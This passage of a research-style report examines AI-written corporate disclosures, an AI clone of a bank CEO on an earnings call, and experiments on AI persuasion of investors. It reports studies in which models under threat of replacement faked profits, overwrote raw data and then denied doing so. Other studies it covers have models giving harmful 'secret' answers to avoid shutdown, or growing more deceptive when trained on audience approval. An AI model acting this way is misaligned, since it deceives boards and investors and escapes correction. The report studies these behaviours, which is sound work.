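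CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* cites a 2025 National Investor Relations Institute survey, which found that nearly 60% of US investor relations staff already used AI in their work. That figure would include someone who only uses a chatbot to summarise analysts' reports, so it is a poor guide to how many disclosures AI helps to write.

### How researchers find AI text

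Surveys depend on what people know and are willing to admit, so researchers also look for traces of AI in published text. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, examined 537,413 corporate press releases and estimated that AI had written or substantially changed up to 24% of the text. CommPRO gives a much lower figure for 2024, up to 4.5% of new text across several types of disclosure. The gap may be partly due to the types of document studied, since many press releases announce products or new hires and carry less legal risk than an annual report.

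Liang and colleagues did not try to decide which releases AI had written. They estimated AI's share of the whole collection, using a method based on how often particular words appear:

frequency in new text = (1 − α) × frequency in human text + α × frequency in AI text

Here α is the share of sentences that AI wrote or substantially changed. The human frequencies come from text written before ChatGPT, and the AI frequencies come from text the researchers generated with a model. If the word "underscores" appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI sentences and 2% of sentences in new press releases, then α is 25%. The real method combines many words, because a single word could become more common for other reasons.

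To test the method, the researchers mixed AI text into old press releases in known proportions. The table gives some of the results for two distribution services:

| Real share of AI text | Estimate for PR Newswire | Estimate for Newswire |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 13.2% | 13.0% |
| 25% | 27.3% | 27.4% |

The method consistently overestimates by two or three percentage points, so its latest figure for Newswire, 23.8% in September 2024, corresponds to about 21%. The figure for PR Newswire, which larger companies tend to use, was 16.5%, or about 13.5% after the same correction.

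Other errors are harder to correct. The method misses AI text that a person has heavily edited, so Liang and colleagues suggest treating their results as a lower bound. But the estimates could also be too high, because people may pick up words that AI models use often. If human writers now used "underscores" in 1.5% of sentences, the true share in the example would be 14%, while the formula would still give 25%. The estimates stopped rising in late 2023, which could mean that most companies interested in AI had already adopted it, or that text from newer models had become harder to recognise.

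To study how investors react to AI text, researchers need to know which calls or sentences contain it. They use detectors, programs that score how likely a model is to have written a passage. A detector can label human text as AI (a false positive) or miss AI text (a false negative). Brian Jabarian, who has compared commercial detectors, says in Chicago Booth Review's *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?* that their quality varies widely and that it is difficult to keep both kinds of error low.

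A fairly good detector can still give misleading results when AI text is rare. Suppose AI wrote 50 of the 1,000 sentences in a set of calls. A detector that catches 80% of AI sentences and wrongly flags 5% of human ones will flag 40 AI sentences and about 48 human ones. A researcher who compares flagged with unflagged sentences will measure less than half of the real difference between AI and human writing.

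*ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) applied a highly rated detector to 32,516 analysts' reports from 2023 and 2024 and found some AI text in only 105 of them, about 0.3%. These could all be false positives too, if the detector wrongly flags about one in 300 human-written reports.

Random errors by AI detectors mostly hide real effects, but errors linked to writing style can create false ones. The University of Kentucky's guidance for teachers warns that boilerplate, or reused standard wording, is more likely to be wrongly flagged as AI-written, and that detectors often miss AI text after further editing. Both problems matter for company reports, which contain a lot of boilerplate and go through many rounds of editing.

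### Whether investors learn more or less

The most favorable evidence comes from *More Than Human*, which looks for AI-generated language in earnings calls from 2015 to 2024. That language was more positive than the rest, but analysts made smaller forecast errors when companies used more of it. Share prices also reacted more to earnings releases, and bid-ask spreads were narrower. (The bid-ask spread is the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell a share. It tends to narrow when dealers worry less that their customers know more than they do.)

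The benefits were greater when the chief executive's own style was unclear or inconsistent in tone, as one would expect if AI mainly repairs bad prose. The results also suggested that AI use caused the benefits. The researchers tested this with instrumental variables, a method that relies on factors that should affect investors only through their influence on AI use.

Managers with stronger incentives to mislead investors used less AI text, which is the best evidence that companies have not turned to AI mainly to deceive. But a manager who starts with an AI draft and then adjusts every sentence for effect could also appear to use little AI, because detectors miss edited AI text. The result is less reassuring about an AI executive, which would write the script every quarter, including when the company had most to gain from misleading investors.

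Nearly eight of the study's ten years came before ChatGPT's release. Few companies could have used a language model to write a script in 2016, so much of the "AI" language from the early years was presumably human writing that resembled a model's. If so, the study may partly measure the benefits of polished writing, whether a person or a model wrote it.

Giulia Redigolo and Niccolò Marcarini analysed more than five million sentences from US companies' risk factors, the section of an annual report that lists what could go wrong, between 2019 and 2024. According to Esade's *When AI writes risk*, AI-generated sentences increased by 38% after ChatGPT's launch. Sections with more of them were shorter and easier to read, but also more repetitive from year to year and less specific to the company. When companies published these sections, trading volume was lower, and prices reacted less and more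 slowly.

Detection errors could explain part of this. A 38% increase means that the detector was already flagging sentences before ChatGPT existed, and most of those must have been false positives. If it kept flagging human sentences at the same rate, about 72% of the sentences it flagged afterwards were also written by humans (1 ÷ 1.38). Without a correction for this, the study partly compares boilerplate with more specific writing, and investors learned little from boilerplate even before companies used AI.

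Earnings calls are a useful check because each contains both a script and live answers. In a Georgia Tech dissertation, *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, Irons (2025) applied two commercial AI detectors to both parts. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in early 2023, AI-like text became more common in prepared remarks but not in managers' answers. A general change in business English would probably have affected the answers too, so the increase in the scripts seems to reflect actual AI use.

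The AI-like text was more positive, less uncertain and more focused on the future. But share returns were more strongly related to the tone of the other text, which suggests that investors gave less weight to optimism in the AI-like text. For act (c), this means a scoring model trained on human calls could overestimate how much a positive AI script would raise analysts' forecasts.

Irons and *More Than Human* could both be right. A well-organised script may help analysts understand the figures and make fewer errors, even if they pay less attention to its adjectives. Risk factors are harder for AI to write well because they contain few new figures, so smoothing the text can easily remove the only details worth reading.

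None of these studies measures how a company chose its text. A detector would give a script the same score whether Alder picked it from 1,000 drafts or used the model's first attempt. The finding that AI text is associated with smaller forecast errors therefore applies to companies that use AI as a writing aid, and may not hold for a company that uses AI to search for the most effective wording.

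The average effect could also hide differences between investors. Esade reports that retail investors, people who invest their own money, traded more in companies whose risk sections contained more AI text, but it found no clear decline in how efficiently the market priced shares. Redigolo suggests that professionals can fill the gaps from other sources, while less experienced investors may take a polished document at face value. Those less experienced investors would also find it hardest to judge the tailored private answers in act (d).

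### Writing for software

Companies began adapting their reports to software before chatbots existed. Cao, Jiang and colleagues, in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, compared companies by how often they could expect machines to download their filings. They used the 2011 publication of Loughran and McDonald's finance word lists as a natural experiment, because the lists gave investors' software a new way to measure tone. Companies with many machine readers then used fewer of the lists' negative words, relative to words that only a general dictionary marked as negative. Human readers had no reason to find a word more negative because it was on a list, so the change suggests that companies were writing for the software.

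The finding also makes those word lists less reliable for later reports, because a company can lower its measured pessimism by using synonyms. Huang and colleagues' research on abnormal tone avoids this problem because its data end in 2007.

Changing the order of a document may fool a language model, though swapping in synonyms is less likely to. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) describes an exercise that Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, sets his students. They try to get a more favorable response from AI models by moving the paragraphs of a company's annual report without rewriting them. Some models are less likely to use what is in the middle of a long document, so moving bad news there could make their response more favorable. Other students then try to undo the bias.

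This is a pure case of act (c), because every sentence stays the same. The article says that some companies already write filings in ways that make AI models more likely to miss unwelcome information, but it names none. The exercise is therefore evidence that the method can work, but weaker evidence that companies commonly use it. An investor could guard against the method by giving the model the sections in several orders and comparing the answers.

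Investors' use of AI may also make it safer for a company to say nothing. Investors normally suspect the worst when a company withholds a figure that it could easily provide. Bertomeu's *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* considers investors who rely on AI that reads disclosures well but sometimes invents facts. These inventions make it harder for investors to tell whether a company disclosed anything, so silence looks less suspicious. Investors also discount what their AI reports, so a company with moderately good news gains less by publishing it. In the paper's data, companies whose disclosures received more AI processing after ChatGPT's launch voluntarily disclosed less.

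*Corporate Communication with AI-Equipped Investors* (Lin, 2025) describes a randomised trial of how managers respond when questions appear to come from software. The trial took place in China, where listed companies hold online earnings conferences in which investors type questions and managers reply in writing. It included 4,049 listed companies, but the final sample contained 2,734 conferences. Each company received four questions, about its current results, its growth prospects, the current state of its industry and the industry's future.

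The researchers used a computerised coin toss to decide how to phrase each company's questions. Half of the companies received them in ordinary language, and the other half in a robotic style with labels such as "inquiry-001" and, where the website allowed it, a chatbot's profile picture. The researchers did not tell managers that investors were using AI, so managers had to infer it from the style.

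*Talk to AI-Equipped Investors* (2025), which appears to report the same trial, found that managers were 13% less likely to answer the AI-styled questions. When they did answer, their tone was significantly less positive. Investors tended to delay trading while these questions were open and then reacted more strongly to the answers. The paper attributes part of the fall in disclosure to managers behaving less strategically.

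Some managers may have mistaken the robotic questions for spam. That would explain the missing answers. It also weakens the comparison of tone, because managers who answer an apparent bot may not be typical. The researchers registered the trial in September 2025, three months after asking the last questions, so registration could not prevent them from choosing their outcomes after seeing the results.

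The trial seems to contradict Cao and colleagues, who found that companies sounded more positive when machines were the audience. The results may differ because managers expected the software to do different things. A program that counts words scores cheerful language higher, while a language model can compare a cheerful answer with the accounts. If that explanation is right, investors who visibly use capable AI could get plainer answers, but they might get fewer.

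Investors also use different models, which may read the same disclosure differently. Mitts, Ofir and Shillo discuss this in *Artificial Disagreement* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, November 2026), starting from the premise that few people would trade a share if everyone agreed on its value. For Alder, disagreement between models would make act (c) harder, because a draft that improved one model's assessment of the company might not change another's. If most investors relied on the same model, wording that misled it would mislead them all at once, and few would be ready to trade against the error.

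In a small comparison described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As*, accounting professor Keren Bar-Hava had ChatGPT and Gemini score 80 sections of management commentary from 20 large US companies. The two models reached nearly identical conclusions in most cases. They disagreed mainly about ambiguous language, where a company trying to influence its readers would have the most room to do so.

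Bar-Hava also reports that by 2024 more than 60% of the companies scored high both for writing suited to machines and for signs of a manipulated tone. Companies with weak results had higher manipulation scores, but one of the signs was upbeat language despite poor results, which a company with good results could not show. The scores may help a regulator decide which reports to read closely, but they are weak evidence that companies manipulate their tone.

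### The Customers Bancorp call

Customers Bancorp, a Pennsylvania bank with $25.9 billion in assets, used an AI clone of its chief executive, Sam Sidhu, on its quarterly earnings call on April 24, 2026. The clone spoke to analysts for nearly half an hour about growth in loans and deposits, a bad apartment-development deal and the bank's plans for AI. Sidhu then came on the line and revealed that they had been listening to a clone. He called it a live demonstration of the bank's commitment to AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. bank CEO lets AI clone take over investor call, surprising analysts* (2026).

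The chief financial officer, Mark McCollom, stressed that his own presentation "was me the whole time". Kelly Motta, an analyst, said she was still recovering from the shock. The analysts then questioned the real Sidhu about deposits, the loss on the apartment loan and slower growth in the bank's payment service.

The bank's shares fell 4% that day and recovered the loss on Monday, when the wider market rose. Investors were also reacting to the bank's results, so the share price does not show what they thought of the clone. The analysts' surprise is more informative because it suggests that people who listen to executives for a living did not recognise the clone as synthetic, though they had no reason to be suspicious and were probably concentrating on the figures.

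Burleigh (2026) reports in *CEO of a $25.9 billion bank had his AI clone lead* that Sidhu told listeners the clone had delivered his remarks and that he had not read them. This doesn't establish who wrote them, so the episode is evidence about AI as a speaker but says little about AI as an author.

The demonstration was also a sales pitch. The clone told investors that AI was the biggest opportunity in a generation for a bank like Customers, and the bank had a multi-year contract with OpenAI to use AI agents across its commercial business. A convincing clone supported that message, and revealing it at the end made the demonstration more impressive. But the late reveal also meant that listeners did not know the voice was a clone while it was describing the bad loan, so they could not decide how much to trust it.

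Burleigh mentions two similar cases. An AI version of Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the payments company Klarna, appeared in a video about its quarterly results, and Eric Yuan of the video-meeting company Zoom used an AI double on an earnings call. All three companies wanted investors to see them as leaders in AI, so their examples are weak evidence of how soon a toolmaker like Alder would do the same.

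### What listeners lose when a clone speaks

What a listener can learn from a statement spoken by a clone is a separate question from who legally makes it. *The Power of Voice* (2012), by William Mayew and Mohan Venkatachalam, used software to score the emotion in executives' real voices on recordings of earnings calls. When analysts were pressing managers with questions, signs of positive and negative emotion helped predict the company's future performance. Analysts did not take those signs into account in their near-term earnings forecasts.

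A cloned voice does not reflect what the executive feels. Sidhu could have been very worried about the apartment loan, and the recording would not have revealed it. Listeners probably lost little on this call, because executives rehearse their opening remarks and the real Sidhu answered the questions. If a clone also answered questions, it would replace the executive's real voice in the part of the call where Mayew and Venkatachalam found the useful signals. A listener who did not know about the clone could be worse off than someone reading a transcript, because the listener might mistake its steady voice for confidence.

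Live answers also contain information that software cannot easily reproduce. *Executives vs. Chatbots* compared executives' answers on earnings calls with several language models' answers to the same questions. The difference strongly predicted abnormal returns and how many analysts revised their forecasts, which suggests that the executives were adding new information. Alder's AI executive could do the same, because it can see the company's order book. But if it answered only from public documents, investors could get much the same answer from their own chatbot.

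A company can adjust a clone's voice as well as a script. Cao and colleagues found that audio software already rated executives as sounding more positive and excited at companies whose disclosures had many machine readers. According to Chicago Booth Review's *On Earnings Calls, Do Executives Mumble on Purpose?*, markets react less to a call when poor delivery makes it hard to follow, and the researchers argue that managers may sometimes speak badly on purpose.

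A human executive can control these vocal qualities only roughly. Alder could generate 1,000 readings of the script it had already chosen, score each one, and use a bright voice when discussing drill orders and a duller one when discussing saws. Every version would have the same transcript, so an auditor who checked only the words would not detect the difference. Alder's owners could prevent this by fixing one neutral voice for every call and forbidding the system to vary it.

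The half-hour delay in telling listeners about the clone could also have affected automated trading. A trading program that scored the emotion in Sidhu's voice would have scored the clone's delivery as his, and could have bought or sold shares before the real Sidhu came on the line. It is not known whether any program did so. Customers Bancorp could have avoided the risk by announcing the clone in its first sentence, though that would have spoiled the surprise.

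## Experiments on how far AI can sway financial choices

The clone on the Customers Bancorp call gave everyone the same speech, but in act (d) Alder's AI executive talks to investors one at a time and answers whatever they ask. Researchers have run many experiments on one-on-one conversations with AI, but most concern products or political opinions rather than investments.

### Two funds and a dollar

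The experiment closest to an investment decision comes from Google DeepMind. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) asked 3,309 people in the UK, the US and India to divide an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. Some then discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to promote one of the funds. The comparison group turned over cards with arguments for one fund and against the other. Both groups received one-sided information, so the experiment measures what a conversation adds to it.

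Among people who had first put most of the money in the other fund, 35% switched after reading the cards. After talking to a model told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, 65% switched. In a third group, who talked to a model with the same goal but instructions not to deceive anyone or invent facts, 62% switched. Participants could then stake a bonus of about a dollar on the mix they had chosen. Of those who had read the cards, 52% did so, compared with 62% and 60% in the two AI groups.

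A company that forbade its AI to manipulate investors would therefore still get most of the effect on their choices. But neither fund was better than the other, so switching did not make anyone worse off. People may also be more careful with their savings than with a dollar.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested decisions in which some options were clearly bad. Of the 233 participants, those given financial tasks chose among four products in imaginary shopping decisions. One product was best for them, and the others were harmful, for example because the product did not exist or did far more than they needed. After a conversation with an AI that secretly promoted a harmful option, people moved to a harmful option in 61% of cases, compared with 28% after talking to a neutral assistant. (The paper's abstract puts the neutral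 figure at 36%.) When the AI was also given a list of psychological tactics, the figure was about the same, at 60%. In both experiments, the hidden goal mattered much more than the tactics.

### Against paid human persuaders

Alder already has people whose job is to persuade investors, so it is useful to compare an AI with people who have an incentive to persuade. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people for *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either one of the remaining 354 participants or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

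Quiz takers gave the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. Their scores changed accordingly:

| | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| No persuader | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude's messages averaged 70 words and the humans' 14, so Claude beat strangers typing quickly into a chat box. An investor relations team that had spent weeks preparing would be harder to beat. Claude also used more words like "completely" and "totally", which seemed to account for part of its advantage.

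Claude's advantage over human persuaders began at about 13 percentage points and fell by about one point with each quiz question, mostly because people became harder to mislead. After a quiz taker had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude's later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Seeing through a human persuader had no such effect. An AI executive that misleads investors could lose their trust in the same way, but investors may have to wait months for results that contradict what it said.

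A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, included finance questions. Across all its topics, arguments for the wrong answer reduced accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8%. The follow-up had no human persuaders of its own, so it is weaker evidence on whether AI is more persuasive than people.

More persuasive text doesn't always lead to worse decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and most also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, but participants' accuracy did not meaningfully change. This AI was meant to predict correctly, while Alder's AI executive might have another goal. Participants also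 learned the right answer after every choice, whereas Alder's investors would get feedback much less often.

### Whether people notice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a real book to keep. A program had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so about 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book by chance.

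| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting which books it promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argued for them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

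The row with the labels is the most relevant to act (d), because an investor who chats with Alder's AI knows whose side it is on. That knowledge reduced the chatbot's influence by less than six points, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot lost more influence when it hid its intent, since it had to argue less openly.

Most participants did not care much which book they got, though. When the researchers offered a dollar instead, only 30% to 39% of each group kept the book. Weak preferences are easy to change, so an investor with a large stake in Alder would presumably be harder to persuade.

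People also find it hard to judge an adviser that isn't trying to sell them anything. For *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues asked 64 volunteers at a university to each play an investor with particular needs. The volunteers discussed four shares with an adviser built on a small Llama model, then ranked the shares. The researchers compared each ranking with an expert's, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

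The correlation was 0.11 with a generic adviser and 0.31 with one that had first asked about the investor's needs. When that adviser misunderstood those needs, the correlation fell to −0.23, so its clients tended to prefer the wrong shares. Yet participants rated the generic and personalised advisers about equally on almost every question. In another comparison, participants were more willing to use an adviser with an outgoing personality than one with a careful personality (5.5 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale). Their rankings were worse with the outgoing adviser (0.12 against 0.26), but each comparison had about 30 people, so this difference in rankings could be due to chance.

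These advisers also read the companies' latest earnings calls as background. A script that Alder had optimised could therefore influence investors who never spoke to Alder's AI.

### What makes a model more persuasive

The largest study of persuasive methods is about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues, then compared their opinions with those of people who had no such conversation. The average conversation moved opinions by about nine points on a scale from 0 to 100.

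A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. About 40% of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring the arguments to the person added only 0.4 points on average. If investors respond similarly, act (d) would work mostly by answering their questions at length, and knowing who they are would add rather little.

The study also tested something very close to act (c) on real people. The researchers trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how each reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for open models with only basic training, but about 0.6 points for the leading commercial models, which a company would be most likely to use. The gain may have been smaller for the commercial models because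 their replies were more alike.

Telling a model to use many facts moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. But with this instruction, only 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions. In the most persuasive combination of methods, which would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate.

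The errors do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly. If so, Alder could check every claim against its records and still lose little influence.

### Training on an audience's approval

A company could also change the model itself by rewarding it whenever an audience likes what it writes. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with sales pitches, election campaigns and social media posts. For sales, the procedure was:

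1. A small model, Llama or Qwen, reads a real product description from Amazon and writes competing sales pitches. Its instructions tell it to stay truthful.
2. Twenty simulated customers, which are copies of GPT-4o mini with different life stories, comment on the pitches and choose one.
3. The researchers train the model to write more like the pitch that most customers chose. In a second version, the model also learns to predict the customers' comments.
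4. The trained model competes against the original on products that were not in the training set.
5. GPT-4o compares each pitch with the product description and looks for misrepresentation.

| Model and training | Contests won against the original | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, choices only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
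| Qwen, choices only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

Human readers also preferred a trained Llama model's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. Misrepresentation rose in all four cases, although nobody had asked for it.

The paper's summary reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different versions of the training. The 14.0% rise is from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. Misrepresentation rose most for Qwen, whose sales hardly increased, so it is not clear that misleading customers caused the extra sales. In the social media results, disinformation nearly tripled for one trained Qwen model but fell for both trained Llama models. The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can make a model less honest without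 anyone intending it, but weaker evidence that a model has to be dishonest to succeed.

A share price could serve as the same sort of reward. It rises when the audience likes the message, and a system that learned from it would repeat whatever came before a rise, true or not. But a price is a much noisier signal, because Alder's shares also react to its profit, its rivals and the news, whereas El and Zou's customers compared pitches for the same product at the same moment. If the price typically moves by 5% on results day and a better script adds half a percentage point, it would take about 400 calls to distinguish that effect from chance. One company holding quarterly calls would need a century to collect that many, but a supplier could do it faster by pooling the results of many companies.

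The simulated customers also never received the product. Investors eventually see the company's profits, and the share price falls if the message promised too much. A reward based on the price the day after a call would resemble El and Zou's experiment, while one based on the price three years later would penalise much of what their models learned. The resemblance is closest if Alder trains its system on simulated analysts, who would provide thousands of clean comparisons and would never find out what the company went on to earn.

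### Investors with their own AI advisers

Investors can use AI too, and it may protect them from cruder kinds of persuasion. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) asked seven models and 1,201 members of the public to act as an investor's adviser. The twelve investments ranged from an index fund to outright frauds, some promising mathematically impossible returns. The investor asked for an honest opinion in some conversations and was already keen to buy in others.

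The human advisers endorsed the frauds 13% to 14% of the time, whereas the models never did so in their first replies across 3,360 conversations. When the investor argued back, 16% to 26% of the human advisers stopped warning about the fraud, but the models stopped in at most 8% of conversations. GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by 2.3 points on a five-point scale after one round of pressure, while those from Claude and Gemini grew slightly stronger.

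This result partly reflects the models' general caution about endorsing investments, since they also endorsed the safe ones less often than people did (44% of the time, compared with 78%). But they could still tell safe investments from fraudulent ones, because they gave almost no warnings about the safe ones.

Alder's optimised script would be harder to detect than these frauds, because its figures are correct and its promises are plausible. An adviser might fail in the same way as Gemini, which identified the clearest frauds as well as the other models did but gave much weaker warnings about medium-risk investments, where it had to infer the problem.

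*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a paper from Spain's securities regulator, found that four AI services made recurring errors when they recommended shares, including using outdated or invented information. The services' forecasts became more accurate when they drew on official filings. Filings would offer less protection if companies reported only twice a year.

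AI advisers may also share some of their clients' weaknesses. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) showed models 1,000 charts of past share prices and asked how much they would invest. Larger models' decisions depended more than smaller models' on chart features that had influenced people in an earlier experiment, so a more capable adviser is not necessarily more rational.

A specific warning about risk may work better than the "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment, which showed people only who would benefit. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* reports a 2024 experiment in which people invested 22% more in scams that AI had polished than in ordinary ones. A simulated browser plug-in that flagged high-risk offers reduced the amount invested in scams by 31%.

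### From one investor to a share price

All these experiments measure what one person decides after a conversation, and Akbulut and colleagues note that theirs only partly addresses the manipulation of groups. The fund that the model promoted was also chosen at random for each participant, so many of the participants' trades would have cancelled out in a real market. Alder's AI executive, by contrast, would push every investor in the same direction.

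Even then, professional investors could trade against them. Suppose the chats persuade small investors to buy 2 million extra shares in Alder, 2% of the company, when professionals think the shares are worth $40. The professionals will sell to them, and some will sell short, which means selling borrowed shares and hoping to buy them back for less. They take on more risk with every share they sell, so they want a higher price for each additional share. If they sell another million shares for each 50 cents above $40, the price rises to $41. If only half as many professionals are willing to sell, it rises to $42.

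Several things limit how much professionals will sell short. A short seller who sells at $42 and buys back at $40 makes $2 a share before the borrowing fee. At 6% a year, the fee is about 63 cents if Alder's next results correct the price within three months, leaving a profit of $1.37. If the correction takes a year, the fee is $2.52 and the short seller loses 52 cents despite being right. The price could also climb to $46 first. The lender would then demand more collateral, and the short seller's clients might withdraw their money before the price fell. Some professionals may prefer to buy early and sell to the next wave of small investors, which pushes the price further from $40.

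Short sellers are therefore the best protection against claims that the next results will test, such as guidance for the coming quarter. They offer much less protection against claims about distant years such as 2030, and less still when a company's shares are hard to borrow or few professionals follow it. The GOAT token had no future earnings that could have proved a short seller right.

Professionals do not correct every pricing error, even in large markets, since the unjustifiably positive earnings releases that Huang and colleagues studied seem to have raised share prices for a while. To test whether a private conversation could do the same, researchers would have to let the people it sways trade with others who know what the shares are worth, and vary how much it costs to bet against the shares.

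## AI models put in charge of a company's accounts

Professional investors can bet against an exaggerated story, but they rely on the company's accounts to judge what its shares are worth. Alder's AI executive would keep those accounts, so an invented profit could also mislead the investors who normally correct the price. Alder could defend act (a), the cut to the warranty reserve, as a matter of judgment, but it could not defend altering the records to turn a loss into a profit. AI models did that in one experiment, but in another they were more committed to truthful reporting than people were.

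### A threat of dismissal

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, made each of four language models the financial manager of an invented company. For each year from 2020 to 2024, the model read files of revenue and expenses, calculated the net profit and reported it to the board. The company made money in the first two years and lost money in the last three. The researchers told the model that the board would replace it if the company made consecutive losses. In a note marked as secret, they added that the board would compare the report with the raw data but that nobody monitored what the model did to that data.

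All four models reported correctly in the profitable years. In the years with losses, they often reported a profit instead:

| | Faked a profit, 2022 | Faked a profit, 2023 | Faked a profit, 2024 | Overwrote the raw data, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 60% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0% | 40% | 80% | 60% |

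The real result for 2024 was a loss of $4.6 million. In one run, GLM-4.5 reported a profit of $11,000 after reasoning that a subtle adjustment was less likely to be noticed. In another, Qwen3 reported a profit of $1.4 million and added that all figures matched the audited data. When the researchers later asked the models whether they had changed anything, GLM-4.5 admitted it had. The other three denied it, even when the researchers pointed to the evidence.

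Each model went through the five years only five times, so 80% means four runs. A true rate between about 28% and 99% could plausibly produce that result, and Qwen3's lower figure may be due to chance. The rise over time is also hard to interpret because each run was one continuous conversation, so a model that had faked the 2022 profit could still see its false report in 2023.

A bigger problem is that the instructions gave the model both a motive and a method. The secret note pointed to the one kind of fraud that the board would not catch. The experiment had no runs in which the company lost money but the model faced no threat, and none without the note, so it can't show how much the threat or the note mattered. A real company probably wouldn't write such a note, although an AI executive with access to the whole ledger could work out for itself which entries nobody checks.

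Lu and colleagues also tried warning the model that it would lose its job if it failed to act fairly. GLM-4.5 stopped faking reports, but Gemini still faked them in 100% of runs, DeepSeek in 80% and Qwen3 in 20%. The warning may have had little effect because the same instructions included a statement that nobody was watching. They did not test a warning backed by real monitoring.

In a larger test, researchers gave 20 models 1,000 invented dilemmas in which obeying the law would lead to the model's shutdown. Each model gave one answer for users to see and another that supposedly contained its secret "inner thoughts". GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its public answers and 92.7% of its secret ones. For Claude Opus 4.1 the figures were 1.5% and 2.9%, although it refused to choose in about a third of cases. Asking a model for secret thoughts comes close to asking it to play a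 villain, so the secret answers don't prove that GPT-5-Chat had a hidden plan. But they suggest that a board should not judge an AI executive by its answers to questions about ethics.

### An honest number that misleads

Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues (2026), in *On humans and AI*, gave people and language models a harder ethical problem. Each played a chief financial officer whose company already had a policy of biased reporting, which investors knew about and corrected for. The officer had to decide whether to end the policy, knowing that the change might mislead investors for a while.

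Suppose Alder earns 49 cents a share and its old policy adds two cents to every report. If investors don't yet know that the policy has ended, they will keep subtracting the two cents:

| | Reported EPS | Investors subtract | Investors believe | True EPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the biased policy | 51 cents | 2 cents | 49 cents | 49 cents |
| Switch to honest reporting | 49 cents | 2 cents | 47 cents | 49 cents |

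Investors form the right belief from the false number, so the true number would mislead them, at least until they noticed the change. An honest manager in Stein's model has the same problem. Alder could announce the new policy, but then it would have to admit to the old one.

The models preferred truthful reporting more strongly than the human participants did, and gave less weight to competing ethical considerations. They also responded more consistently to the institution's ethical guidance, whereas people became more indecisive under pressure from management. The models' policy choices matched their own moral judgments more closely, and people found the models more persuasive. People tended to follow a model's advice when it came with an explanation. Without one, they seemed to discount the advice and sometimes reacted against it.

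This result is compatible with the faked profits because the two experiments gave the models different tasks. Lu's models had to report a loss that could get them removed from their position, and they had the tools to hide it. The finance chief in the second experiment chose between two policies that a decent person could defend, and neither involved inventing revenue. A model could favor honesty as a policy and still alter a file when its own position depended on the result.

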